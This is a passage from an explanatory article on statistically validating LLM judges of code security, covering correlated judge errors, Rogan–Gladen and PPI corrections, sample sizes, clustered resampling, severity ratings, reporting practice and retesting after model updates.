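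Language models share mistakes in this way. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine models in a panel were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such item. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) proves that if a common hidden factor affects all the judges, a method that assumes independence can give worse answers than necessary no matter how many judges vote. According to *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026), if independence is not assumed, the votes generally give only a range of possible error rates.

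When all the reviewers make the same mistake, their agreement gives no warning of it. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that a measure of uncertainty based on how a panel splits is zero for any unanimous panel, right or wrong. The best way to find out how common shared mistakes are is to run executable checks on a random sample of functions, including ones that everyone called secure.

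### How much of the code is insecure?

The share of programs that a judge flags is usually not the share that is insecure, because its missed flaws and false alarms rarely cancel out exactly. If θ is the true share of vulnerable programs, then:

share flagged = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The first part is the vulnerable code that the judge catches, and the second is the secure code that it wrongly flags. Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which researchers devised in 1978 for imperfect screening tests:

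θ = (share flagged + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.80 flags 40% of programs, θ is 0.20 / 0.65, or about 31%. As a check, if 308 of 1,000 programs are vulnerable, the judge flags about 262 of them and about 138 of the 692 secure ones, which makes 400, or 40%.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction works only if the judge flags vulnerable code more often than secure code, because otherwise the denominator is zero or negative. The estimate can also be negative. For example, if this judge flagged only 15% of some new programs, its false alarm rate on them could not be 20%, and the correction would not apply.

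Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the share of programs the judge flags in a large set and corrects it by the average difference between the reviewers' and the judge's verdicts on a small random sample. It doesn't require estimates of sensitivity and specificity. If the judge flags 40% of the large set and 41% of the sample, while reviewers flag 32% of the sample, the correction is 9 percentage points and the estimate is 31%. A refinement, PPI++, gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they predict the reviewers' verdicts poorly.

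Researchers have only recently applied these methods to language model judges. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend Rogan–Gladen and provide intervals that include the uncertainty in the judge's error rates. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI is more precise in large samples when people check a random part of the data. Their formulas make it possible to compare the methods on the example above, with 1,000 programs that only the judge assessed and 200 random ones that reviewers assessed too:

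| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Judge's uncorrected share | 40% ± 3 points, although the true share is 31% |
| Reviewers' verdicts on 200 programs, without the judge | 31% ± 6.4 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 31% ± 9.5 points |
| PPI | 31% ± 6.6 points |
| PPI++ | 31% ± 5.3 points |

The uncorrected figure is wrong, although it has the narrowest interval. Rogan–Gladen and ordinary PPI are both less precise than using the 200 human verdicts alone. Only PPI++ is more precise, and with it the judge's 1,000 verdicts improve precision about as much as 90 extra human verdicts would. Even an unlimited number of verdicts from this judge would improve it only as much as about 120 extra human verdicts.

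Lee and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the Rogan–Gladen correction. If a judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% for the correction to be able to beat human labels alone. None of the seven judges they tested was good enough on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, but GPT-4.1-mini was good enough on an easier benchmark.

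PPI can fail when the checked sample isn't random. Suppose reviewers checked a set in which half the programs were vulnerable. The same judge would flag 52.5% of that set, so PPI would subtract only 2.5 points and estimate 37.5% for the new code. Rogan–Gladen would still give 31%, as Lee and colleagues show, provided that the judge's error rates hadn't changed. If the study deliberately oversampled some kinds of code, weighting each item by the inverse of its chance of selection corrects PPI.

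In security, it is risky to assume that a judge's error rates will be the same on new code, because the mix of vulnerabilities may differ. A judge might find 95% of injection flaws and 60% of missing permission checks. If 70% of the vulnerable programs in the validation set have injection flaws and the rest lack permission checks, its overall sensitivity is about 85%. If those proportions are reversed in the new code, the same judge's sensitivity falls to about 71%.

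Comparisons between models are even less reliable. Suppose 30% of the code from each of two models is vulnerable, but the judge's specificity is 0.80 on the first model's code and 0.75 on the second's, perhaps because the second has an unusual style. The judge flags 39.5% and 43%, a false difference of 3.5 points. Correcting both figures with the first model's error rates raises the false difference to 5.4 points, because the correction divides it by 0.65. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a severe case with answers to biology questions, in which a shared correction ranked the better model as the worse one with high confidence. The only good way to prevent this error is to have people label code from each model.

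None of these methods corrects the reviewers' errors. In RiskyPy, even a perfect correction would give an insecure share of 40% or 66%, depending on which reviewer supplied the reference labels. When reviewers disagree this much, it is more honest to report a range. Both reviewers called 18 of the 50 programs insecure, and they disagreed on another 17. If they were right whenever they agreed, the insecure share is between 36% and 70%. For large collections, Nakamura and colleagues calculate such bounds using disagreement between models in place of disagreement between human reviewers.

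### How many items are enough?

For an agreement rate of 75%, the number of independent items that gives an interval of plus or minus 5 points is:

1.96² × 0.75 × 0.25 / 0.05² = 288

The interval is plus or minus 12 points with 50 items and plus or minus 8.5 with 100. Narrowing it from plus or minus 5 points to plus or minus 2.5 takes four times as many items, or about 1,150.

These figures apply only to overall agreement. If 22 of 300 functions are vulnerable and the judge finds about 85% of those 22, the confidence interval for its sensitivity is roughly plus or minus 15 points. A judge that misses none of 30 flaws could still miss almost 10% of flaws in the long run.

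The width of the interval also depends on whether the functions are independent. Functions from one repository often share authors, coding style and safety checks, so a judge that gets one wrong may get the others wrong too. Suppose 300 functions come from 30 repositories, ten from each, and the correlation between results in the same repository is 0.2. The sample then gives only as much precision as 300 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 107, independent functions, and the interval is plus or minus 8 points instead of 5.

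Resampling by repository accounts for this. The researcher draws 30 repositories at random from the original 30, allowing repeats, and includes every function from each one drawn. The researcher then calculates the agreement, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the range containing the middle 95% of the results. If the study sampled more heavily from some groups of code, the agreement calculation also needs to use each function's sampling weight.

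A single large project can dominate the results even with resampling by repository. In *CheckerBench*, 107 of the 300 tasks come from Linux and the rest from 166 other repositories. Resampling by repository would leave Linux out of about 37% of the samples and include it at least twice in another 26%, so the interval would depend heavily on how Linux differed from the other repositories. Reporting Linux separately would be clearer.

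Resampling functions or repositories shows how results might vary with other code, but not with other reviewers. With only three reviewers, no formula can estimate the variation between reviewers well. The study can at least report the judge's agreement with each reviewer, so readers can see whether the result depends on one person.

When two judges assess the same functions, the analysis should compare them function by function. For example:

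| | Second judge matches the reference | Second judge doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| First judge matches the reference | 210 | 33 |
| First judge doesn't | 18 | 39 |

The first judge matches 81% of the reference labels and the second 76%. Treating these as results from separate samples gives an interval for the difference of −1.6 to 11.6 points. A paired analysis gives a narrower interval, 0.4 to 9.6 points, because it removes the variation from functions that were easy or hard for both judges. The same applies to a comparison between a judge and a reviewer. When resampling, the researcher must keep both assessors' answers to a function together, as Fiedler also recommends for comparing models.

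### Severity ratings

For severity, weighted kappa can use a penalty that grows with the square of the distance between levels. In Anthropic's November comparison, weighted kappa was 0.73, lower than the ordinary kappa of 0.78, even though 97.9% of the ratings were within one level of each other. It was lower because the few large disagreements were very large. One side rated 17 findings critical and the other rated them low, and these 17 account for more than a third of the total penalty.

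A study should also report how often the judge's rating was higher than the reviewers' and how often it was lower, and the score a judge would get by always giving the most common level.

The alternative annotator test can handle severity ratings if the point in each round goes to whichever of the judge and the left-out reviewer is closer to the remaining reviewers' ratings. If a team only wants to know which flaws to fix first, Calderon and colleagues suggest converting the ratings to ranks before running the test. Dawid–Skene is less suitable because it treats each severity level as a separate class. *AGORA* (2026) shows that if the underlying quality is continuous, Dawid–Skene converges to the closest approximation it allows, and more data will not correct this.

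### What to report

A judge can agree with people about as much as they agree with each other and still do badly on the items where the people agree. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) used a judge to classify whether chatbots kept, softened, dropped or replaced a claim after a user objected. Kappa was 0.52 between the judge and an annotator and 0.54 between two annotators, which the researchers interpreted as a sign that the categories were hard for everyone. But the two annotators agreed on 69 of the 100 responses they both labelled, and the judge matched them on only about 31 of those. When the researchers merged the four categories into two, the judge matched the annotators on 85% of the responses where the annotators agreed.

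Alnasser and colleagues deserve credit for reporting the number that makes this visible. A validation of a security judge should include at least the following:

- The full cross-table of the judge's answers against each reviewer's, including "depends on deployment" and "cannot decide". Readers can calculate nearly any other measure from it.
- Agreement between reviewers beside the judge's agreement with individual reviewers, on the same items and with the same measure. A comparison with the majority answer is a useful addition but not a substitute.
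- Separate results for items on which the reviewers agreed and items that they disputed.
- Missed flaws and false alarms for each class of weakness, as counts as well as percentages, because some classes will contain only a few items.
- Intervals for the main results, with the number of repositories and the unit of resampling.
- How the researchers chose the code, with the sampling weights if some kinds had a higher chance of selection.
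- The reviewers' security experience, the definition they applied and the evidence they saw.
- The exact model version, the date of the run, the full prompt, the settings, any tools or notes the judge received, and how the study combined repeated verdicts.

If the code is public, the study should release the individual answers too. Many of the calculations in earlier sections were possible only because the papers happened to include enough totals to reconstruct their tables.

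### When the judge changes

The judge needs a new test before anyone relies on a new model version, even if the provider describes the update as minor. It also needs one after any change to the prompt, the reasoning setting, the tools or the notes that accompany the code. Retesting usually takes little work because the reviewers' labels are still valid. The team runs the new version on the same items and compares its results with the old version's, function by function. People need to check only the functions where the new version's result differs from both the old version's result and the reference label, since the new version may have found a real flaw that the reviewers missed.

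The old items are not enough if the model's training data may include their answers, or if the team has used them to adjust the prompt. The team also needs new reviews when the kind of code changes, for instance because a company adopts another programming language or a different model starts writing its programs. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so a team that uses a hosted judge should pin the version or, if that isn't possible, rerun the test regularly.

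Any correction also needs the new version's error rates. Suppose the judge in the earlier example keeps its sensitivity of 0.85 but its specificity falls from 0.80 to 0.70 after an update. It would flag 47% of the same programs, and a correction using the old error rates would put the insecure share at 41%, making the code seem much less secure than before even though only the judge had changed.
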